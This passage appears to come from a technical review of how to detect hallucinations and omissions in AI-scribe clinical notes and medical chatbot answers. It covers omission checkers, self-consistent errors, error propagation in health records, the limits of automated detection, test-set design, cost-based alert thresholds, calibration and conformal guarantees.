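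Judges probably miss omissions more often than inventions because they can search the transcript for an invented allergy that appears in the text, but must identify a missing allergy without that cue. Physicians don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewing physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of other planted errors.

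### Listing the facts first

Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped detect omissions, whereas different wording, more votes and an automatic search for better prompts did not produce a usable detector. For example, if a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, one model call lists the allergy without seeing the note, another grades it as critical, and a third checks only whether the note records it. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

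The prompt search had produced a prompt with the same instruction, but the judge had no room to reason and couldn't carry it out. When Fox and colleagues let the judge reason at length, it caught more omissions with this single prompt than with the separate calls.

| | Separate calls | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
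| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What the clinician receives | The missing fact and its severity grade | A score below 10 |

If 300 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the separate calls would flag about 74 of them and wrongly flag 19 complete notes. Most flags would be worth reading, but about 226 incomplete notes would go unflagged.

The severity grade makes the first method practical. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* also describes a check for omissions, which looks in the summary for a match for every statement in the patient's record. But a good summary leaves out most of a long record. When Fox and colleagues tried a crude version that checked about 62 ungraded facts per consultation, it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

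Averaging the results also hides omissions, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In a smaller test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a threshold on the share of facts present caught 7.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and had the same false-alarm rate.

Both methods usually miss an omission when the note mentions the missing fact somewhere else. For example, a note may omit a finding from the examination section but cite it as a reason for the diagnosis. The separate calls flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions lose the least information, and a reader of the whole note can recover the fact, but a colleague who reads only the examination section will miss it. In 55 of 61 cases the remaining mention was under a different heading, so Fox and colleagues suggest checking each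 section separately, but they have not tested this.

The benchmark also makes omissions look easier to detect than they are. Fox and colleagues found that neither method's threshold carried over from the benchmark to 261 notes from the scribe census. The single prompt flagged 44.2% of the notes in which the census had verified no error. Some of those notes may contain real omissions, so this is an upper limit on the prompt's false-alarm rate. With a new threshold, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of the others.

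No independent clinician has judged whether the deleted facts belonged in the notes. A physician agreed with the separate calls over the best ordinary judge on all ten disputed notes, but that physician co-wrote the study. A clinic that uses the separate calls should also keep an ordinary judge, because a list of facts from the transcript doesn't show what the note has added.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

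Semantic entropy and similar measures detect errors that change from one answer to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that don't change. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. For four open models answering trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on changing errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low AUC on self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples.

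The other methods Tan and colleagues tested also did worse on these errors, but the drop was smaller. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The models date from 2024 and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current systems.

How often a repeated answer is wrong depends on the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of repeated answers are wrong in some datasets. Models may also learn common misconceptions from people's writing, and on questions about these, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

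Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer to medical exam questions. They drew eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on licensing exams, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models can also repeat the same wrong answer. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, asked each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same question 500 times. Several set-ups answered "acute tonsillitis" every time, when the correct diagnosis was a viral throat infection.

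One remedy is to challenge the model's unanimous answer with outside evidence. Wang and colleagues had the model write searches for evidence against its answer, retrieved medical documents, and had it answer eight more times using them. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed for 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without the documents, changed none of the MedQA answers, so the documents caused the changes.

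The challenge separates wrong answers from right ones better than chance, but not well enough to correct them automatically. Among 1,000 unanimous answers with MedQA's error rate, 134 would be wrong. The challenge would change 19 to 36 of those and 29 to 48 of the 866 correct answers. It works better as a reason to withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues combined it with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. Their system then answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and declined the rest, which lowered the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%.

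A second model from another family can also help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and probably makes fewer mistakes anyway, so two equally good models might share more errors. Tan and colleagues also trained a probe on the second model's activations as it processed the first model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding this probe raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

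Both remedies are less direct than checking the claim against a trusted source. They are most useful when a chatbot answers a question that the medical database doesn't cover.

### Errors already in the record

If a summary repeats a mistake from the patient's record, no check against that record will detect it. The mistake doesn't count as a hallucination under the definition used here, but it is as dangerous to the patient as if the model had invented it.

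*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* measured how often planted diagnoses spread in this way. One model reworded a passage in a patient's notes, then added a diagnosis that the doctors had not confirmed, worded as a possibility. Another model summarised the original and altered records. Of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness, 24.6% appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the original. The rate was 16.1% for unrelated diagnoses. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones.

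The models nearly always kept "possible" or a similar word, so the summaries were faithful to the record. General quality scores did not detectably change. But of the 14 planted diagnoses that the reviewing clinician accepted as errors, seven carried over into the summaries, and five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. A faithful summary can therefore harm a patient by leading the next doctor to investigate a disease that nobody suspected.

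The records in this study predate the use of language models to write notes. As AI-written notes accumulate, a model can use an earlier model's unsupported claim as evidence.

The best available remedy is to compare parts of the patient's record with each other. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes *EHR-ReasonCon*, a dataset for which trained annotators compared 105 hospital notes with the same patients' tables of test results, drugs, measurements and diagnoses. The tables did not support 2,195 of the 8,042 items in the notes (27%). For discharge summaries alone, the share was 42%.

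The annotators labelled an item as inconsistent whenever the tables failed to support it, so these figures aren't error rates. The note may be right and the table incomplete. Clinicians can still use a mismatch to see where to look. The team's program for finding mismatches first excludes past history and future plans, which the tables for the current stay wouldn't contain. It then queries the tables for each remaining item. To check a claim such as "blood pressure fell overnight", it has to find the readings, put them in order and decide whether the change counts as a fall.

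This method can't catch a mistake that staff entered in both places. For the most dangerous claims, such as those about allergies and current medicines, a system should also trace the supporting entries to the earliest one and show its date and author. Five notes containing the same copied guess then count as one piece of evidence, and the clinician can ask the patient whether it is correct.

### Facts that nobody recorded

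A transcript contains only what people said and the microphone picked up. If a doctor notices a rash and doesn't mention it, the rash won't be in the transcript. A detector will then flag the rash if the doctor types it into the note and miss the omission if the note leaves it out. The omission benchmark can't measure how often detectors miss such omissions because its lists of facts come from the transcripts.

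When an answer is inaudible, as in the case of the invented aspirin allergy, a detector can establish that the transcript doesn't support the entry, but not whether the patient has an allergy. Deleting the entry would leave a gap that the next clinician could mistake for "no allergies", so the note should state that the answer was inaudible.

A model's confidence doesn't reliably show when clinical information is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed clinical information from medical questions. The models' confidence hardly changed, and answers that were both wrong and confident increased substantially.

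Asking for missing facts improves diagnosis more than rewording the question does. Abbasian and colleagues gave five models 1,034 descriptions of synthetic patients, leaving out the symptoms that would settle the diagnosis. The models' first answer was the exact diagnosis in at most 11.0% of cases, and rewording the question made little difference. When a separate program asked the simulated patient up to five questions and gave the models the answers, the share rose to between 57.7% and 71.1%. The program also resolved the case of the throat infection that some of the models had called tonsillitis 500 times.

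Much of the improvement came from the study's design. The researchers had removed exactly the information that the program then asked for, and the simulated patient always answered correctly, whereas real patients forget and misunderstand. Three respiratory diagnoses also made up two thirds of the cases, and a program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%. The study still supports asking for missing information instead of guessing it. An AI scribe could do this by showing the clinician "allergies: answer inaudible" before the visit ends.

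### Disputed and outdated knowledge

A chatbot's answer may match one guideline and contradict another, or match a guideline that experts have since replaced. There is little evidence on how detectors handle these cases. The closest study is *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), in which specialists commented on human-written and model-written summaries of headache research.

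On controversial topics, the specialists valued expert judgement, sometimes without a reference, and warnings that it was too early to draw a conclusion. A checker that looks for a supporting passage could flag such judgements as unsupported. The specialists also objected to doses that researchers had tested in trials but regulators had not approved. The checker would miss this problem because the trial report supports the dose. These are reviewers' comments, so they don't show how often either mistake happens.

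Comparing several models may not reveal outdated knowledge, because they could all have learned the same old advice, such as the former threshold for lung cancer screening. The practical remedy is still a maintained collection of guidelines marked with their dates. When current guidelines disagree, the detector should show the clinician the conflicting passages instead of a single verdict.

### A theorem about what detection requires

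In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a detector could work even with unlimited time and data. They start from a collection of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given world, but it doesn't know which world is the real one. It receives true statements about the real world one at a time, in any order, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether the model would produce a given statement.

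After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point onwards.

In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers. The first world contains all of them, the second contains the multiples of 2, the third the multiples of 3, and so on. If the real world is the second one, the detector receives the even numbers in some order. A model that produces the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are not even. Every even number also belongs to the first world, in which 3 and 9 are true, so no number of true examples can rule that world out.

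The first theorem is that a detector can succeed only if the real world can be identified from true statements alone. This is possible exactly when the collection of possible worlds meets a condition that Dana Angluin published in 1980. Each world must contain a finite set of statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. Few collections meet this condition.

Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for the multiples, but that collection does meet the condition. In the world of multiples of 2, for example, the smallest number is 2, which must eventually appear. From then on, a detector that uses the smallest number so far to choose a world will always choose the right one.

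A collection that does defeat every detector contains the worlds {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the world of all whole numbers. Suppose the model can produce every whole number:

1. The detector sees 1 again and again. The real world may be {1}, in which case the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually answer "hallucinates".
2. As soon as it does, the number 2 appears and repeats. The real world may now be {1, 2}, so the detector must eventually give the same answer again.
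3. The sequence continues in this way through every whole number. The real world is then the one with all the numbers, and the model never hallucinates. The detector has given the wrong answer infinitely often.

The second theorem covers a detector that also receives a list of false statements, labelled as false. The detector can check whether the model would produce any of them. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear on the list it receives. This works for every countable collection of worlds, meaning the worlds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

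Karbasi and colleagues sensibly conclude that labelled errors are essential for training detectors, but a clinic can't use their theorems to predict how well a particular detector will work. The detector in the first theorem has no way to check whether a statement is true in the real world. A patient's record provides that check for many statements, such as a statement that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to claims that an accurate record covers.

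The theorems also address a different question, which is whether a model ever produces a falsehood. A clinic already knows that its AI scribe sometimes does, and needs to know which sentence is wrong. The model in the theorems also receives no prompts, so each of its statements is either always true or always false. In clinical notes, whether a statement such as "takes warfarin" is true depends on the patient.

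The positive result is equally limited. It requires correct labels for every possible statement in the long run, and it gives no bound on how many labels the detector needs before its guesses become reliable and no way to tell when it has reached that point. A vendor therefore can't cite the theorem as evidence that 10,000 labelled notes are enough. The theorems also don't cover omissions, because a model that produces no output never hallucinates under this definition.

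## Testing a detector and setting its alert thresholds

Published scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a particular clinic, because test sets often contain different kinds of errors from the clinic's notes, and usually far more of them. A team therefore has to test the detector on the clinic's notes before setting the alert threshold.

### Building the test set

The best test set is a random sample of notes from the AI scribe in use, with clinicians' labels based on the transcript. Random sampling matters because positive predictive value depends on how common errors are, but when errors are rare, the sample must be large to include enough of them. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated and a note averaged 29 sentences. At that rate, a team has to label about 235 notes to collect 100 hallucinated sentences, and about 535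 to collect 100 major ones. If the detector finds 90 of 100 errors, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 83% to 94%. The interval widens to 70% to 97% if it finds 18 of 20.

Planting errors in correct notes is an easier way to measure sensitivity to a rare kind of error, such as a wrong dose. The team should report those results separately, because the extra errors would inflate the positive predictive value.

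A test also stops being fair once someone has used its notes to improve the detector. Fox and colleagues used a program to search for a better prompt for their fact checker. The program accepted or rejected each candidate by testing it on notes from 20 consultations. On those notes, the winning prompt was 5.2 percentage points better than the original at ranking a flawed note below its clean version. On 47 consultations not used in the search, it was 2.3 points worse than the original.

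Notes about the same consultation or patient should all go into either the development set or the test set. Otherwise, a detector could score well by recognising details from the development set. The effect may be small. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) split their data by document in *CARE*, a study of flagging errors in medical summaries, and then searched for repeat patients. They found few, and removing them changed the error rates by at most 0.1 percentage points. A clinic that sees the same patients every month would have many more repeat patients.

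### Clinicians' notes as an answer key

Several public datasets pair consultations with clinician-written notes, which researchers often treat as the correct answers. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these notes against their transcripts, 53 from the PriMock collection of mock UK consultations and 45 from ACI-Bench, a set of simulated US visits. All 98 contained at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per PriMock note and 7.1 per ACI-Bench note.

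| Kind of discrepancy | All | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 930 | 495 |
| Statement with no support in the transcript | 347 | 102 |
| Statement that is wrong | 293 | 196 |
| Uncertain statement recorded as definite | 163 | 93 |
| Total | 1,733 | 886 |

In one consultation, for example, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

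The 100% figure depends on the strictness of the single language model that made the comparisons. The PriMock notes are also deliberately brief, which adds to the missing facts. In a separate check, the same extraction method recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for other consultations. This shows that the method rarely overlooks a fact, but the check did not measure how often it reports a discrepancy that a clinician would dismiss. Even if half of the material discrepancies were false alarms, the reference notes would still contain an average of between four and five real ones.

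These discrepancies can make a detector's score too high or too low. Suppose the patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the clinician's note leaves it out, and the AI scribe records it. If the clinician's note is the answer key, the test will count the correct entry as a hallucination and penalise a detector that accepts it. The answer key should therefore come from the transcript.

### Generated errors and errors from real use

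Many medical test sets contain errors that a language model was asked to write. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 10,000 questions and correct answers based on medical research abstracts and had a model write a false answer to each question. Three small models then had to pick the correct answer from each pair. The team labelled a false answer easy if one model chose it, medium if two did, and hard if all three did. If none of the models chose the false answer in any of several attempts, the team kept the attempt closest to the correct answer and labelled it easy.

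GPT-4o, the best detector tested, reached an F1 of 0.737 overall and 0.625 on the hard cases when given only the question and one answer. Adding the source text raised its overall F1 to 0.877. This improvement is the most useful result, since an AI scribe's checker will have the transcript.

The scores are hard to interpret. If half of the answers are false, a program that always replies "hallucinated" gets an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the score of every model except GPT-4o in the test without the source. The three models that selected the false answers were also tested, so the selection lowered their scores.

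Many of the "hallucinated" answers also contain nothing false. Of these "hallucinated" answers, 76% are of a type that misreads the question. One example asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer says that vitamin C is a water-soluble vitamin with a role in immune function. A detector loses points for accepting this statement, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

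Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, tested how often models hallucinate when prompts are designed to mislead them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote health conversations to include a false premise, or wrote questions that couldn't be answered from the case reports they were about. One question was about a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. Sixty physicians checked the 4,695 cases and their marking criteria. Failure rates ranged from 29.1% of the criteria for Claude Sonnet 4 to 59.0% for Qwen3-235B.

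The rates describe how 2025 models behave under provocation, so they don't predict how often a chatbot misleads ordinary patients. They also include some failures that are not hallucinations. For example, one criterion for the CRHI question requires the answer to discuss kidney function, so an answer could fail by omitting it. DeepSeek-R1 marked all the answers, including its own. Lu and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't account for severity. The models' answers are more useful than the rates for testing a detector, because the models made these errors without being told to write something false.

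Errors from ordinary use are the most realistic but the hardest to label. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) argue that errors written on request differ from those in real conversations. They labelled 800 answers from public chatbot conversations in 2023 and found hallucinations in 31.4%. The subjects were general and the models are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about clinical text. Three annotators agreed only moderately on the first half (kappa 0.591), and one person labelled the rest.

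Fox and colleagues measured how much a detector's score depends on the type of error. Their best ordinary judge ranked the flawed version of a note below the clean one in 93.9% of pairs when a model had inserted the error, but in only 82.7% on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with errors that physicians labelled. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct MEDEC texts, it caught 51.3% of those with errors. The two ranking results aren't directly comparable, because MEDEC has no transcripts and the judge had to rely on medical knowledge.

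### Thresholds that failed on real notes

The thresholds that Fox and colleagues set for omission detectors on their benchmark also failed on commercial scribes' notes. The table compares the benchmark results with those for 261 notes from the scribe census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified errors.

| Detector and rule | Benchmark: notes with an omission flagged | Benchmark: clean notes flagged | Real notes: verified omission, flagged | Real notes: no verified error, flagged |
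|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge, score below 8 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate calls, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, score below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The single prompt flags any note that scores below a perfect 10. This rule works on the benchmark because at least 90% of its clean notes score 10, but only 55.8% of the real notes with no verified error did. A repair process had filled in missing facts in the benchmark's clean notes, and no commercial scribe's notes are repaired this way. The figures in the last column are upper limits because the census may have missed some omissions.

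Changing the judge hurt performance less than changing the notes. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the single prompt and its threshold flagged 6.4% of clean benchmark notes. Among the real notes with no verified error, the share flagged ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so one threshold may not suit even two products in the same hospital.

Lowering the single prompt's threshold from 10 to 8 made the prompt usable on the real notes. But Fox and colleagues chose the new threshold on the same notes they used to measure it, so the result probably overstates the prompt's performance. A clinic should choose its threshold on one set of local notes and test it on another.

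Default thresholds can also leave too many hallucinations undetected. Bedi and colleagues set a limit of 15% on the share of summaries with an undetected hallucination. When they ran several detectors at the default threshold of 0.5, five of seven combinations of detector and dataset exceeded that limit.

### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and checks notes with 29 sentences each, of which 1.47% are hallucinated. In 100 notes, it produces the following results:

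| | Any hallucination | Major hallucinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with such an error | 43 | 19 |
| Correct flags | 38 | 17 |
| Missed errors | 4 | 2 |
| False flags | 143 | 144 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 10% |

Each note therefore has about 1.4 false flags, and about four in five flags are wrong. For major errors, the calculation assumes that 0.65% of sentences contain one and that the detector looks only for these errors, wrongly flagging 5% of all other sentences. Nine in ten of its flags are wrong. If false alarms are independent, a 29-sentence note with no errors has a 77% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁹).

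Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% while keeping the 5% false-alarm rate would increase the share of correct flags only from 21% to 23%. For half of its flags to be correct at 90% sensitivity, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, or about 0.6% if only major errors count.

A test report should state both the detector's sensitivity and the number of flags per note. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)* follows this principle in testing a checker of AI-written care plans. Its two main outcomes are how accurately the checker flags hazards and how many alerts clinicians receive and accept.

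### A threshold for each severity grade

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong. A single threshold on *p* treats an invented allergy and a wrong date alike. A better rule compares the harm of flagging a correct claim (C_false) with the harm of leaving a wrong one unflagged (C_miss).

| Decision | Cost if the claim is correct | Cost if the claim is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
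| Flag | C_false | 0 | (1 − p) × C_false |
| Do not flag | 0 | C_miss | p × C_miss |

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the rule: flag the claim if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs 1, the thresholds for three severity grades could look like this:

| Grade of the possible error | Cost of a miss | Calculation | Flag if the probability of error exceeds |
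|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 200 | 1 / 201 | 0.5% |
| Supporting | 20 | 1 / 21 | 4.8% |
| Peripheral | 2 | 1 / 3 | 33% |

With these penalties, the detector should flag an allergy that has a 3% chance of being wrong but not the wording of a pleasantry that has a 20% chance. If the grade is uncertain, the team can average the penalties, weighted by the probability of each grade. A claim with a 25% chance of being critical and a 75% chance of being peripheral has an expected penalty of 51.5 for a miss, so its threshold is 1.9%.

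The rule assumes that every flag leads to a correction and that checking a correct flag takes no time. If clinicians correct only half of the flagged errors, a flag prevents half as much harm, and the critical threshold doubles to about 1%. If they correct every flagged error but checking a flag takes a minute whether or not it is right, the threshold becomes C_false / C_miss. This barely changes the original critical threshold but raises the peripheral one from 33% to 50%.

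The 0.5% threshold for critical claims is very strict because it is below the average probability of a major hallucination, 0.65%. A detector with no information would give every sentence that average, so the rule would flag every critical claim in the note. The detector saves the clinician work only if it can correctly give some critical claims, such as a particular dose or allergy, a probability below 0.5%. If it can't, clinicians will have to check every critical claim, and the team should make this quick by displaying the matching line of the transcript beside each one.

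The hospital's clinical safety lead and clinicians who will read the notes should decide together how much weight to give a missed error relative to a false alarm. They should also ask patients about harms that clinicians may underrate. Developers should not set these weights alone, because missed errors harm patients, false alarms take up clinicians' time, and a vendor may prefer a product that raises few alerts in a demonstration. In England, hospitals could record the weights in the risk assessment that DCB0160 already requires them to make.

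Few people can put a number on the harm of a missed allergy, so it is easier to ask how many correct claims a clinician would check to catch one wrong one. If the answer is 200, that is the ratio for critical errors. At 15 seconds a check, the clinician would spend 50 minutes per error caught at the threshold, and the group can decide whether that is worthwhile.

### Calibrating the probabilities first

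The cost rule works only with calibrated probabilities. If 10% of the claims given a 3% probability of error are wrong, a detector with a 4.8% threshold will miss supporting errors that it should flag. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) points out that language models' own confidence scores are often miscalibrated.

Training on artificial test sets causes a predictable distortion. A detector that learned from a set in which half of the claims were wrong will give probabilities that are far too high for real notes. A team can correct this with odds, which are p / (1 − p):

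real odds = stated odds × (odds of an error in real notes / odds of an error in training)

If half of the training claims were wrong, the odds of an error in the training data were 1. At an error rate of 1.47%, the odds in real notes are 0.0149, so the correction multiplies the detector's odds for each claim by 0.0149. A probability of 90%, or odds of 9, becomes about 12%. Without the correction, a 4.8% threshold would flag claims with only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being wrong. The correction assumes that real errors resemble the training errors, which is doubtful if the training errors were generated, so the team still has to check the result on its own notes.

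Local calibration has three steps:

1. Run the detector on a random sample of local notes that clinicians have labelled.
2. Fit a curve that converts each score into the share of claims with that score that were wrong. Logistic regression needs less data, while isotonic regression, which only requires that higher scores never mean lower risk, can follow an irregular pattern.
3. On separate notes, group the claims by their new probabilities and compare each group's average with its actual error rate.

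The lowest probabilities take the most data to verify. A team would expect ten errors among 2,000 claims with a stated error probability of 0.5%. If it finds exactly ten, the 95% interval for the true error rate still runs from about 0.2% to 0.9%.

Some scores are too coarse for setting precise alert thresholds. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a list of facts to check, it assigned only four different scores across 198 notes. Calibration can attach a probability to each score, but it can't separate claims with a probability of 0.5% from claims with a probability of 5% if they share a score.

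### Scoring graded output

A risk-graded classifier can miss an error, or it can find the error and give it the wrong grade. A confusion table shows both. In this invented example, the detector checks 6,800 claims, of which 100 are wrong:

| Correct grade | Flagged as critical | Flagged as supporting | Flagged as peripheral | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 18 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
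| Supporting | 6 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Peripheral | 0 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 20 |
| No error | 67 | 168 | 100 | 6,365 | 6,700 |

The detector's overall sensitivity is 88%, but it is 95% for peripheral errors, 90% for supporting errors and 80% for critical ones. The detector found and correctly graded 18 of the 30 critical errors (60%). Of the 91 flags it graded critical, 18 (20%) pointed to a critical error.

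Weighted kappa measures how well the grades match among the 88 errors that the detector found. It works like ordinary kappa but gives partial credit when grades are close. With linear weights on three grades, an exact match counts as 1, a difference of one grade as 0.5, and a difference of two as 0. The observed agreement is (68 + 0.5 × 19) / 88, or 0.88. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the row and column totals, is 0.62. Weighted kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.68.

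Weighted kappa leaves out the errors that the detector missed. It also penalises grading a critical error as supporting as much as grading a supporting error as critical, although only the first mistake could leave a critical error uncorrected. It needs many examples to give a precise estimate. When a physician on Fox and colleagues' team regraded 20 facts without seeing the existing grades, weighted kappa was 0.63, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.86.

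The hospital can also compare detectors using the threshold rule's weights for missed errors (200 for critical, 20 for supporting and 2 for peripheral). The detector in the table missed six critical, five supporting and one peripheral error, for a weighted total of 6 × 200 + 5 × 20 + 2, or 1,302. A second detector that missed two critical, ten supporting and four peripheral errors would have a lower overall sensitivity (84%) but a weighted total of only 608. If both raised the same number of false alarms, the hospital should choose the second.

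The grades on the flags that clinicians will receive also need checking. A physician on the same team regraded ten facts that the separate-calls detector had reported as critical omissions. The physician rated one as critical without seeing the detector's grades, and six after reviewing the facts again with more context. All ten mattered clinically, so the detector was finding real omissions but probably grading them too high.

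### Letting the detector decline to answer

A detector can also abstain, passing a doubtful case to a person. Pandit and colleagues added a "not sure" option to their test. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of the answers. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.762, but it gave a definite verdict on only 27.9%. A clinic that adopted either model would have to check at least 66% of the answers by hand, so a test should count every abstention as work for the clinician.

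Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps a particular kind of error below a set limit. They don't need calibrated probabilities, because the procedure works with any score. Bedi and colleagues applied one to medical summaries. GPT-5-mini rated each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the system averaged the ratings. It flags a sentence if the average is at or below a threshold, which it sets as follows:

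1. Choose a limit, such as 15%, on the share of summaries that may contain an unflagged hallucination.
2. Take *n* summaries with labels, and for each possible threshold count the summaries with at least one unflagged hallucination. Call this number *k*.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the limit.

With 99 labelled summaries and a limit of 15%, *k* can be at most 14. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next summary is a failure.

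The researchers tested this on five kinds of text, with summaries by Llama 3.3 70B:

| Text | Summaries with a missed hallucination | Sentences flagged | Hallucinated sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation transcripts | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 82.9% |
| Discharge records | 12.8% | 22.6% | 94.9% |
| Research articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 86.2% |

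All five stayed below 15%. Methods that offer the same guarantee by withholding whole summaries rejected 28% to 84% of them, including many with no hallucination, so flagging sentences is far more practical. But sentence flagging does not limit false alarms, and given the error rates in these texts, only about 22% to 49% of the flags were right. *Act or Defer*, a conformal method for medical AI models, instead limits the share of wrong selections when it selects patients for immediate action, and it defers the rest.

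A 15% limit on the share of all notes with an undetected hallucination can be weaker than it sounds. If hallucinations occur in 35% of notes, as Asgari and colleagues' rate implies, the limit allows a detector to miss one in up to 43% of the affected notes. At most 18.7% of all notes in that study had a major hallucination, so a detector could meet a 15% limit on major errors while missing them in four out of five affected notes. A hospital should set a much lower limit for critical errors. Even if the detector misses none during testing, a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled notes, and in practice many more.

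### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee holds only if new documents come from the same mix as the labelled ones. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge records and applied it to long ones, the share of records with a missed hallucination rose to 17.5%. A new AI scribe or a new clinic can have the same effect. Recalibrating the threshold restores the guarantee, but the workload may change. When GPT-5 wrote the consultation summaries instead of Llama, the system had to flag 62% of sentences to stay within the 15% limit.

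Whether the system meets the 15% limit on summaries with an unflagged hallucination also depends on the labels, which GPT-5 supplied. In 15 consultation summaries that two clinicians also labelled, GPT-5 found on average only 48% of the sentences that a clinician marked as hallucinated. By the clinicians' labels, three or four of the 15 summaries (20% or 27%) contained an unflagged hallucination. That is above the limit, but the sample is too small to show whether the true rate is also above it. Across all 46 summaries that the clinicians labelled, the system flagged 88% of the sentences they marked as hallucinated. A hospital can avoid relying on GPT-5's labels by calibrating on clinicians' labels instead.

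The limit applies to the average over all documents, so it could hold for a hospital as a whole even if the detector misses far more errors in notes about children or consultations through an interpreter. A team that wants the limit to hold for one of these groups has to calibrate on that group's notes.

Adding another filter after calibration invalidates the guarantee. To catch omissions, Bedi and colleagues' system shows the clinician a source sentence only if it is both important and missing from the summary. When they calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated test for whether the sentence was missing, the average share of undetected omissions rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the 15% limit. A hospital would also lose the guarantee if it calibrated its alerts and later muted a category that seemed too noisy.

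## Clinician review and monitoring in daily use

Even a detector that performs as well in the clinic as in testing misses some errors, and the clinician who signs the note is supposed to catch them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, requires users to review and approve all AI scribe output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

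### What signing clinicians catch

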